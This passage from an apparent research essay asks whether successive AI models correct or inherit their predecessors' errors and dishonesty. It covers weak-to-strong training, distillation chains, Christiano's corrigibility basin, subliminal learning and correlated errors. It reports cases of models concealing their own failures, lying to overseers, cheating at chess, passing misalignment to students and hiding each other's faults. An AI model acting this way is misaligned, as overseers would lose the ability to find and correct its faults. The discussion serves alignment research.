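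They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points and recovered 50% of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would score zero. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later papers use the same measure, and Anthropic's Claude agents reached 97% on it.

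The measure gives a net result. In this example, the student might have corrected 18 of its supervisor's 40 points of error and introduced 3 points of its own, which would make *c* 0.45 and *n* 0.05 in the recursion. Other combinations would give the same 50%, so the share recovered does not determine *c*.

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4 that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more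 than 20%. This counts against the argument, because predicting preferences is the task closest to what a supervisor does when it grades a successor.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within a single pass through the labels. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training with unlimited labels would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. Some of the correction in weak-to-strong training may therefore occur only because training stops early.

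Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit when data is limited. They also tried adding a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's own confident predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Plain training had evidently left some of the large model's knowledge unused. However, the method relies on the student's confident predictions being mostly true, and it would entrench a confident mistake about veltorin.

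Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why later models might do worse. Their students had read a great deal of human text during pretraining, including text at the level of the answers they were supposed to discover, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. The students may also have had no existing representation of how a small model errs, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well and could imitate it more easily. The second reason seems to apply to lineages too, since a successor that has read millions of its predecessor's answers may be able to predict how the predecessor would answer questions about veltorin.

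Theory also suggests that greater capability has mixed effects. Lang and colleagues' condition, described above, requires that a successor cannot fit its supervisor's mistakes without making others. In a related result for linear models, Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie outside what the student can represent.

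A more capable successor can represent more truths, but also more of its supervisor's errors. This may explain why, in the OpenAI experiment, larger students of a given supervisor recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks but less of it on chess.

The evidence so far concerns training on labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, very little data, or rewards that the model generates itself. Models that quickly reached a high training reward had mostly memorised, while models that improved slowly also did better on new questions. Models whose written steps logically supported their answers before the training were more likely to be in the slower group. A small Llama model failed under all three conditions, but succeeded under all three after the researchers gave it further pretraining and worked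 examples of reasoning. A successor's ability to withstand a poor supervisor therefore seems to depend on its earlier training as well as its size.

### Does the successor state what it knows?

A successor may represent a label as false and still repeat it, though the argument assumes it will correct the label. Researchers have tested an easier version of this assumption by asking a model to reconsider its own answer without new information. If the first answer didn't reflect everything the model had learned, reconsidering should often produce the correct one.

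Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran this test on 29 open-weight models and measured the share of wrong answers that a model corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong. These correspond to *c* and *n* in the recursion, applied to one model's first and second answers. Asking models to reconsider lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations.

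Two models in the study each corrected 35% of their errors, but one became more accurate and the other less. Llama-3.1-8B started with only 17% of the mathematics problems right. It changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, but had so few right answers that its accuracy still rose to 43%. Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% of the yes/no questions right and changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Those 159 new errors outnumbered its 122 corrections, so its accuracy fell by about a point. If these rates stayed constant over further rounds, the small model's error rate would settle near 35% and the large model's near 13%, slightly above its initial 11%. A model that is already accurate benefits from reconsidering only if it very rarely changes right answers.

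The type of question matters at least as much. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and found that revising answers improved average results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to "true" or "false" so that a formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. On this puzzle, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. But on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Across that benchmark's subtasks, the gains were larger where two AI judges rated the answers as easier to verify.

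This largely reconciles the two studies, since a model reading a passage has no simple procedure for checking a yes/no answer. It also limits how much unaided correction can help across successive models, because it removes visible errors most reliably and leaves hidden ones in place.

Asking a model repeatedly to revise its answer does not reliably correct its errors. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (*Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, 2025) gave six models up to five chances to revise. When the models answered in free text, accuracy rose in the first round or two, then often levelled off or fell as they began replacing correct answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, they kept their correct answers but rarely abandoned a wrong first choice.

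*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the errors that remain in stronger models are deeper. If so, *c* would fall as a lineage becomes more capable, at least for corrections that rely on the model alone.

Outside feedback helps, but models do not make full use of it. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second model that knew the correct answer, and for some tasks had the full solution, explained each mistake to the first model without revealing the answer. On competition mathematics, even the best models fell 15–25% short of what they could have achieved by using all the feedback, after as many as ten attempts. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. The models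 date from early 2025, and the newer ones in the study seemed to benefit more from good feedback, so current models may make better use of it.

None of these experiments penalised the model for changing its answer. Correction is harder for a successor whose supervisor marked down every warning about veltorin, because its training specifically rewarded the false answer. The results therefore probably overestimate how often a successor would contradict its training.

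### Do the corrections reach the next generation?

Burns and colleagues also tried a short chain. They put two models of intermediate size between a small teacher and a much larger student, and each model labelled data for the next. This worked better than direct teaching on chess, where large jumps in size had worked badly, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

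Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi ran a longer chain on chess puzzles from the website Lichess. A model reads a description of the board and writes a move, which counts as correct if it matches the puzzle's official best move. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model teaches a larger one, which teaches the next, and so on up to the 14-billion model. Before training on puzzles, these models scored zero and often failed to write a valid move, so the researchers first trained the smallest model on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers, which raised its accuracy to 6.9%. Each student then trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled by its teacher.

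The chain had two versions. The plain version used a random selection of the teacher's labels. The filtered version used only the labels that a second, much smaller network rated most reliable. This network, called a trust function, used the teacher's internal activity as the teacher finished writing a move to estimate the probability that the move was correct.

The columns below show the accuracy, in per cent, of students of different sizes. Differences along a row therefore combine the effect of the chain with the effect of using a bigger model. The effect of the chain alone is the difference in accuracy between two students of the same size, one taught by the chain and the other taught directly by the smallest model.

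| Source of labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model directly, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Plain chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model directly, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The plain chain rises from 30.1% to 39.1%, but mostly because the models get larger. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels that were only about 7% correct already reached 38.1%, almost as high as with correct answers. The last teacher in the plain chain was right about 34% of the time, five times as often as the smallest model, but its 14-billion-parameter student scored only 1 point higher. The labels may mainly have taught the larger models how to write a move, which let them use the chess they had learned in pretraining. A move that differs from the official answer may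 also be reasonable. The result supports the premise that wrong labels need not overwrite knowledge, but it is weak evidence that corrections accumulate.

They do seem to accumulate in the filtered chain. Its advantage over direct teaching grows from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. The final model also scores about 8 points higher than a model of the same size trained on the same number of correct answers.

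However, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on puzzles with known correct answers, which let it select labels that were about 95% correct from a teacher that was right 7% of the time. The filter also uses the internal activity of one particular teacher, so each new teacher in the chain would need its own filter and more correct answers to train it. The chain therefore received correct answers from outside as it went along, and its gains are not self-correction in the sense used here. A filter that needs no correct answers gave less consistent results. When the researchers kept the labels the smallest model was most confident in, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter students did better than with randomly selected labels, but the 14-billion-parameter student scored 37.5%, slightly worse than with random selection.

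Some of the filtered chain's success also has little to do with correcting errors. The researchers kept the puzzles that the filter had selected for the 14-billion-parameter student but replaced the smallest model's labels with the official answers. The student scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% when trained on official answers to randomly chosen puzzles. Most of its advantage over ordinary training on correct answers therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The official answers were also slightly worse for training than the smallest model's labels, apparently because some of the supposedly wrong moves were stronger than the official ones, according to the chess engine Stockfish.

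When trained on one set of multiple-choice questions, the filter worked well on others, but when trained on chess, it was little better than chance at judging multiple-choice answers. A developer would therefore need correct answers to similar questions in every field where a filter is used. Such answers exist for chess puzzles, school mathematics and some medical questions, but they are scarce for judgements about whether a research plan is sound.

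Li and Cai prove that comparing a, student's answers with its supervisor's cannot always show whether the student is more accurate, even with unlimited unlabelled questions. They construct two situations in which each model gives the same answers but the truth differs. In the first, the student's average squared error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, so the student is worse. In the second, the student's is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25, so the student is better. A developer cannot tell from the answers alone which situation applies, but a limited number of correct labels can show which it is. The construction is a worst case for linear models, and a real developer will often have other clues, but it explains why the chess chain's filter needed a source of correct answers.

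### When a better student makes a worse teacher

Correct answers are not always enough. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the student, on mathematics problems that came with correct solutions. The student writes its own attempt, and at every step a teacher supplies probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

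In the first round, the original model, M0, learned from a frozen copy of itself that could also see the correct solution. This produced a slightly better model, M1. In the second round, M1 taught a fresh copy of M0 without seeing any solutions, and the resulting student, M2, did better than M1. Wu and colleagues then tried to continue for more rounds.

| Model | Starts as a copy of | Teacher | Accuracy |
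|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | – | – | 18.33% |
| M1 | M0 | M0 with solutions | 19.44% |
| M2 | M0 | M1 | 23.15% |
| M3 | M0 | M2 | 19.44% |
| M4 | M2 | M2 with solutions | 3.33% |
| M5 | M2 | M4 | 6.11% |
| M6 | M0 | M4 | 5.19% |

M2 was better at mathematics than M1 but worse at teaching it. On a test of 90 competition problems, each attempted six times, M1's student reached 23.15%, while M2's student, M3, reached only 19.44%. The difference is 20 answers out of 540, and chance may account for part of it. When M2 went through another round with a teacher that had access to the solutions, its accuracy fell to 3.33%, a drop far too large to attribute to chance.

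The solutions were correct, so false labels cannot explain the collapse. Wu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between teacher and student. A teacher that is given the solution favours steps that a student without it has no basis for taking. At first, teacher and student are similar enough for the teacher's guidance to be useful. As training changes the student, it produces attempts that the frozen teacher would never have produced, and the teacher's guidance on how to continue them becomes misleading.

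The researchers observed this directly when they extended the first round to 200 training steps. Accuracy peaked at about 22% and then fell to 9%. Over the same run, the overlap between the teacher's and student's 16 most likely continuations fell from 89% to 79%. Showing M1 the solutions again while it taught also cut its student's accuracy, from 23.15% to 12.22%. The researchers did not publish the same measurements for the round that produced M4, so this explanation of the collapse is likely but unproven.

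M5 is the clearest counterexample to this argument. It began as a copy of M2, which was about seven times as accurate as M5's new teacher, M4. If a student stronger than its supervisor reliably kept its advantage, M5's accuracy should have stayed close to 23%, but it fell to 6.11% after 100 training steps. The chess students may have fared differently because each of their labels was a single move, whereas M4 influenced every word of M5's reasoning. M5 may also have kept some mathematical knowledge that it could no longer turn into a finished solution, which accuracy does not measure.

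Wu and colleagues noticed the collapse because competition problems have known answers. Any developer with an answer key would have discarded M4 before using it to train another model, but a developer who had only M4's evaluation of its own work might have used it to train M5.

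## Whether an honest model builds honest successors

M4 ruined its student's mathematics without intending to mislead. Lies are a different problem, because greater capability alone does not remove them. Whether a dishonest habit survives depends on what each model is trying to do when it shapes the next one.

### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives an influential reason for optimism. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people notice and correct the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed about its behaviour and leaves them in control.

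Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences. An agent with a slightly wrong copy of its overseer's preferences would therefore pass on the copy, errors included, and its successors might add errors of their own. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would behave differently. His argument needs five premises:

1. The agent aims at what its overseer actually wants, and treats its own picture of this as a guess.
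2. It knows that the overseer would want the guess to improve.
3. It can predict which actions the overseer would object to, especially deception.
4. When it helps to build a successor, it therefore builds one with a better picture of what the overseer wants.
5. No single step changes the agents so much that the first premise stops being true.

If all five hold, agents that start out wrong in many different ways reach roughly the same good outcome. Christiano calls these starting points a "basin of attraction", by analogy with a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it is released. Developers would then only need to get close enough to the target, and later generations would correct the remaining errors.

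The second premise is modest, since an agent needs to know very little about people to know that they want to be understood correctly. For the third, Christiano argues that predicting whether somebody is being misled is easier than devising the deception, and that more capable agents will predict it better. But a liar can make the same prediction, so the argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is about motive. Christiano says that an agent which cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values could become an adversary if those values diverged slightly.

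Applied to honesty, the argument is that a supervisor that wants people to know the truth will report its own doubts and faults to whoever trains the next model. Suppose it has read conflicting pages about veltorin and labels the mixture safe, but tells the developer it is unsure. The developer can then look up the pharmacology before the successor learns the error. An honest supervisor that is wrongly confident the mixture is safe has no doubt to report, so it will pass on its mistake.

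A simple recursion shows where the edge of such a basin might lie. Let *u* be the share of its own faults that a supervisor conceals from the people training its successor. Some of these faults are the very habits that make it conceal things. Suppose that it discloses those habits as readily as its other faults, and that the developer fixes whatever it discloses. A share *u* of the old concealment then survives, and training adds a fixed amount *g* of new concealment, so the successor's share is

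*u′* = *u*² + *g*

with a maximum of 1. If *g* is 0.1, a lineage that starts by concealing 60% of its faults goes to 46%, 31% and 20%, and settles near 11%. A lineage that starts at 90% goes to 91%, 93% and 96%, and ends up concealing everything. The resting point and the edge of the basin are the two solutions of *u* = *u*² + *g*, which are (1 ± √(1 − 4*g*))/2, or about 11% and 89%. If *g* is above 0.25 there is no solution, and concealment grows from any starting point.

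The numbers are invented, and real developers don't fix every fault they hear about. But the recursion illustrates the central idea that disclosure helps developers repair the faults that limit disclosure. It also shows that a basin can disappear if training keeps adding enough new dishonesty.

### Reliable wholes from imperfect parts

Christiano's argument was part of a plan for training powerful AI. Many copies of a weak but trusted model would work together on problems that none of them could solve alone. A new model would learn to imitate the group, and copies of the new model would then form the next, more capable group.

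Yudkowsky objected that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. He imagined good people who each carry out one small step of a computer program by hand. If none of them understands what the program does, their goodness doesn't affect its output. Similarly, a thousand honest copies of a supervisor might each check one page of a successor's safety report and truthfully confirm that it is accurate, even though the report misleads by leaving something out.

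Christiano agreed that a system does not automatically inherit the good qualities of its parts, but he replied that misalignment comes from specific processes inside a system that optimise for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought much of the remaining disagreement was empirical, because it depends on whether difficult intellectual work can be divided among weak agents.

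Yudkowsky also worried about imperfect imitation. It is easy to test that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would add no hidden extras, but one that only looks right to human judges could add anything they can't detect.

Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either. He proposed two safeguards: a smarter overseer with some access to the weaker model's internal workings would check the model's output for harmful side effects, and developers would search for situations in which the model would behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

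This reply helps less with an ordinary lineage than with Christiano's plan, where the overseer is a group of models that together are smarter than the model they train. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is less capable than its successor, so the successor could hide things that the supervisor would not recognise even with access to the successor's internal workings.

The fifth premise is also disputed. Christiano quotes a warning, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that an AI could seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is clever enough to reconsider the principle behind its behaviour. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how an agent reasons, not to be a rule the agent would re-examine. He concedes that learned corrigibility does not by itself protect against reliability failures, which any machine-learning approach will face.

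### How broad the basin is

The overseer may be wrong too. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that a corrigible AI and its overseer together form an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. People may overweight a contemporary ideology, for example, or lack interest in arguments against their moral beliefs. The pair would reach good values only if human values, as well as corrigibility, had a broad basin of attraction. But in that case, approaches that teach an AI human values directly would benefit too, and corrigibility would lose much of its special appeal.

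One commenter guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful, but very thin in some directions. Another replied that corrigibility at least avoids locking in today's wrong preferences. Dai was not persuaded, because overseers could still lock in their errors if they had bad preferences about how their own views should change.

Honesty is a somewhat easier target than human values as a whole, because whether a model misreports its beliefs does not depend on anyone's moral philosophy. But Dai's objection still applies to training. He mentions that many powerful people prefer advisers who reinforce their beliefs. A developer with that preference would teach a supervisor to leave out its doubts, and a supervisor that aimed only to please the developer would comply. The basin for honesty therefore requires a supervisor that aims for people to know the truth even when they would prefer not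 to hear it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that most deficiencies in corrigibility would repair themselves, but argues that over a long enough time a system will probably develop one that doesn't. In his example, an AI comes to believe that it must look after its operator's close friends. If the operator later turns against those friends and orders the AI to obey without exception, the AI keeps its exception for them and lies about it.

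Another commenter replied that a system that pretends to accept a change is already outside the basin, and that AI systems do not develop deficiencies spontaneously. Byrnes agreed with the first point. To the second, he answered that developers train a system on some measurable objective, and the system can improve on that measure while getting worse at something else they care about. People have no formula for corrigibility, so they cannot train on it directly.

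The commenter's definition protects the basin claim from counterexamples by counting every fault that doesn't correct itself as outside the basin. Models inside the basin then improve by definition, so a developer can't use the claim to determine whether a particular model is inside.

### A model that is honest except about its own failures

A supervisor could tell the truth about everything except its own failures. It might warn patients about veltorin, admit when the medical evidence is thin and point out its developer's mistakes. But if it wrote 10,000 training examples and a bug corrupted 500 of them, it would report that all 10,000 were fine. Training could plausibly produce such a model if graders score reports of success above admissions of failure.

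This supervisor would do very well on a broad test of honesty, because few of the questions would concern its own failures. But its *u* in the recursion is 1, because it conceals all its faults, including the habit of concealing them. The developer never learns what to repair, so the supervisor is outside the basin, while a model that lies about many subjects but admits this when asked could be inside. A small increase in how much a model conceals its own faults can take it out of the basin, so average honesty is a poor guide to whether a lineage will correct itself.

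Other models could supply the missing reports. The supervisor is honest about failures that are not its own, so a second model with the same exception would report the 500 corrupted examples. Two such models reviewing each other's work might bring the lineage back into the basin, depending on how widely each one applies the exception. A supervisor that wrote its successor's training data might treat the successor's failures as its own, and two copies of one model might hide each other's failures.

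Such a gap in a model's honesty is more likely if honesty training changes its behaviour only in situations like those in the training data. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic, writing in a December 2026 update on his team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

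Kutasov and colleagues' result suggests that training material matters a great deal. A developer who wants a supervisor to admit its failures may do better to teach it why honesty matters than to drill it on admitting them. But the test covered general misbehaviour, so it does not show that a model trained this way would report its own corrupted data.

### Traits that pass without intent

The fourth premise holds only if a supervisor with good intentions controls what it passes on. Research on *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires another model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, suggests that this control is incomplete.

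Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the output, they trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, the student then named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. For a control student trained on the output of a teacher with no favourite, the figure was 12%. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code.

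Teacher models can pass on misalignment as well as a preference for owls. The student of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, Scientific American reports. When someone told the student they had had enough of their husband, it recommended murdering him in his sleep. According to the study, a model that is misaligned at any point in development might transfer the misalignment to later versions through its data (quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*).

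Cloud's explanation is that training a student to resemble its teacher in one way tends to make it resemble the teacher in others. If the two begin with the same parameters, the teacher's preference for owls is a small shift in those parameters, which slightly changes the number sequences the teacher writes. When the student learns to write similar sequences, its parameters shift in a similar direction, and it starts to prefer owls too. This would also explain why the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

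A shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in their initial parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. With a shared starting model, 97% of students were affected, and the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial parameters and the data order differed, 19% were affected, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

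Differences between models gave less protection when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. In this setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But some of the training signal was fairly direct, since the teacher's probabilities could favour animal names even where the text contained none. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the signal, almost nothing passed from one small model to a larger one.

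It is unclear how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it results from LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. But Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the parameters of a far smaller model, so the claim in the title looks too strong.

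Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. They trained a student to continue numbers written by a wolf-loving teacher, using the standard opening instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in only 12.9% without it. A trait that appears only in familiar conditions has less influence, but it is also harder for a tester to find.

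### From owls to dishonesty

None of these experiments measured whether a tendency to lie passes through unrelated data. A love of owls is much simpler than selective dishonesty, which requires a model to recognise when it should lie. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Owls*, in which Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Their students trained only on number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. Neither group answered in French on prompts with men's names.

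The students had thus partly learned both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it, without seeing an example of either. The exception in the thought experiment has the same form, but its trigger is the model's own failures rather than women's names. That trigger is more abstract than a name, however, and the French rule passed on only weakly.

Dubiński and colleagues also made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game it could not win otherwise. After training on the teacher's numbers, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The rate was at most 7.3% for students whose teachers had no cheating tendency or had random changes to their internal activity, so training on numbers alone does not explain the rise.

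In the chess experiment and the main French one, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers themselves. When students learned from the numbers alone, passing on the French rule took 50 times as many sequences. The rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

These results weaken the basin argument in one respect, because a supervisor that sincerely wants honest successors may still pass on a bad habit it doesn't know it has, through data that neither it nor the developer would think to check. The same mechanism should carry good traits too, so an honest supervisor might make its successors slightly more honest even if it only writes their mathematics exercises. That is a reasonable inference from Cloud's explanation, but these experiments did not test it.

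Over several generations, the effect seems to fade slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because most of their teachers' output passed the filter, so the lineages are not a random sample.

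When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding this shift to the original model's activity made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the instruction. A tester who looked only at behaviour in that setting would have concluded that the trait had disappeared.

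Results are similar when ordinary training text openly displays a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misalignment and contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' answers or documents. The traits mostly faded or stayed level. Only 12 of the 270 trials with documents showed amplification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale from the fourth round onwards. Models that amplified a trait this way usually also became less coherent, and one that began with a belief in luck ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

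Traits grew reliably under a different procedure, in which each new model started from the previous model's parameters and was trained to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. When Roe and colleagues instead started every round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. Restarting therefore seems a useful precaution against a dishonest habit that strengthens with each generation, although the new model can still learn the habit from its predecessor's data.

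## Mistakes that supervisor and successor share

When an honest supervisor is confident in a false claim, only another model that does not share the mistake can detect it.

Suppose three models check 1,000 false statements in turn, and each catches 90% of the errors that reach it. If they fail independently, the first leaves 100 errors, the second 10 and the third 1, or 0.1%. Suppose instead that all three models accept the same 50 statements as true, and each still catches 90% of the rest independently. The other 950 errors shrink to about 1, but the 50 shared ones pass every check, so about 5.1% of the errors remain.

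More accurate checkers would barely help. If each caught 99% of the ordinary errors, 50 false statements would still get through. Three checkers that each caught only 70% of errors but failed independently would let through 27. The outcome depends mainly on *error correlation*, which is how much more often models fail together than their accuracies alone would produce. For shared errors, *c* in the recursion is close to zero, however capable the successor is.

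### Two measures

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions that both get wrong. It leaves out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

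Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead counted agreement on all questions and subtracted what chance would produce. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA is 0 if the models agree exactly that often, 1 if they always agree with complete confidence, and negative if they agree less often than independent models would. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that splits its probability between two answers partly agrees with a model that chooses either one.

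Two independent models that each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly would both be right on 49 questions and give the same wrong answer on 3, so their expected agreement is 52%.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 45 |
| Only one right | 30 | 50 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
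| CAPA | 0.25 | −0.08 |

Kim and colleagues' measure of agreement on wrong answers is the same for both pairs, but three times as many errors would go undetected in the first pair if one model checked the other. CAPA reflects that difference. Agreement on wrong answers is still useful because it distinguishes models that hold the same false belief from models that only fail on the same hard questions.

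### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

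More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company had a larger effect than accuracy.

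Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so it is unlikely that accurate models make similar errors just because they miss only the hardest questions.

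*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions with a misleading detail. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. However, the study's overlap measure automatically falls when one model fails much less often than the other, which may explain some of the difference.

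Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer because one might have learned from the other. In a lineage, the successor does learn from its supervisor, and the two usually share much of their pretraining data, so their errors are probably more alike than those of the pairs in the study.

### Effects on training and grading

Shared errors help explain why weak-to-strong training works better on some tasks than on others. Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. The more the two models' answers differed before training, the more the student gained. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but this partly reflected the gap in accuracy between the two models, and it shrank to −0.35 once they controlled for that gap.

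The students seem to have gained from the difference in two ways. Like Burns and colleagues, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of each student on correct answers. On questions that the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it often kept its own knowledge. On questions that the copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, presumably because it had learned something from the supervisor. Neither kind of gain is possible on questions that both models get wrong.

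A supervisor that grades other models can also overrate weaker ones and underrate stronger ones, because it treats its own mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. Suppose such a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, 56 of them on questions that the judge also gets right, and gives the judge's wrong answer on another 11, so it scores 67. A stronger model gets 90 right, but the judge is wrong on 12 of those, so only 78 count. It gains 6 points for mistakes it shares with the judge and scores 84. The judge has overrated the weaker model by 7 points and underrated the stronger one by 6, so it measures a gap of 17 points when the real gap is 30.

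Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges. The judges overrated weaker models from their own company or family the most. For a lineage, the lost 12 points are the worrying part, because the successor loses marks where it has corrected its supervisor.

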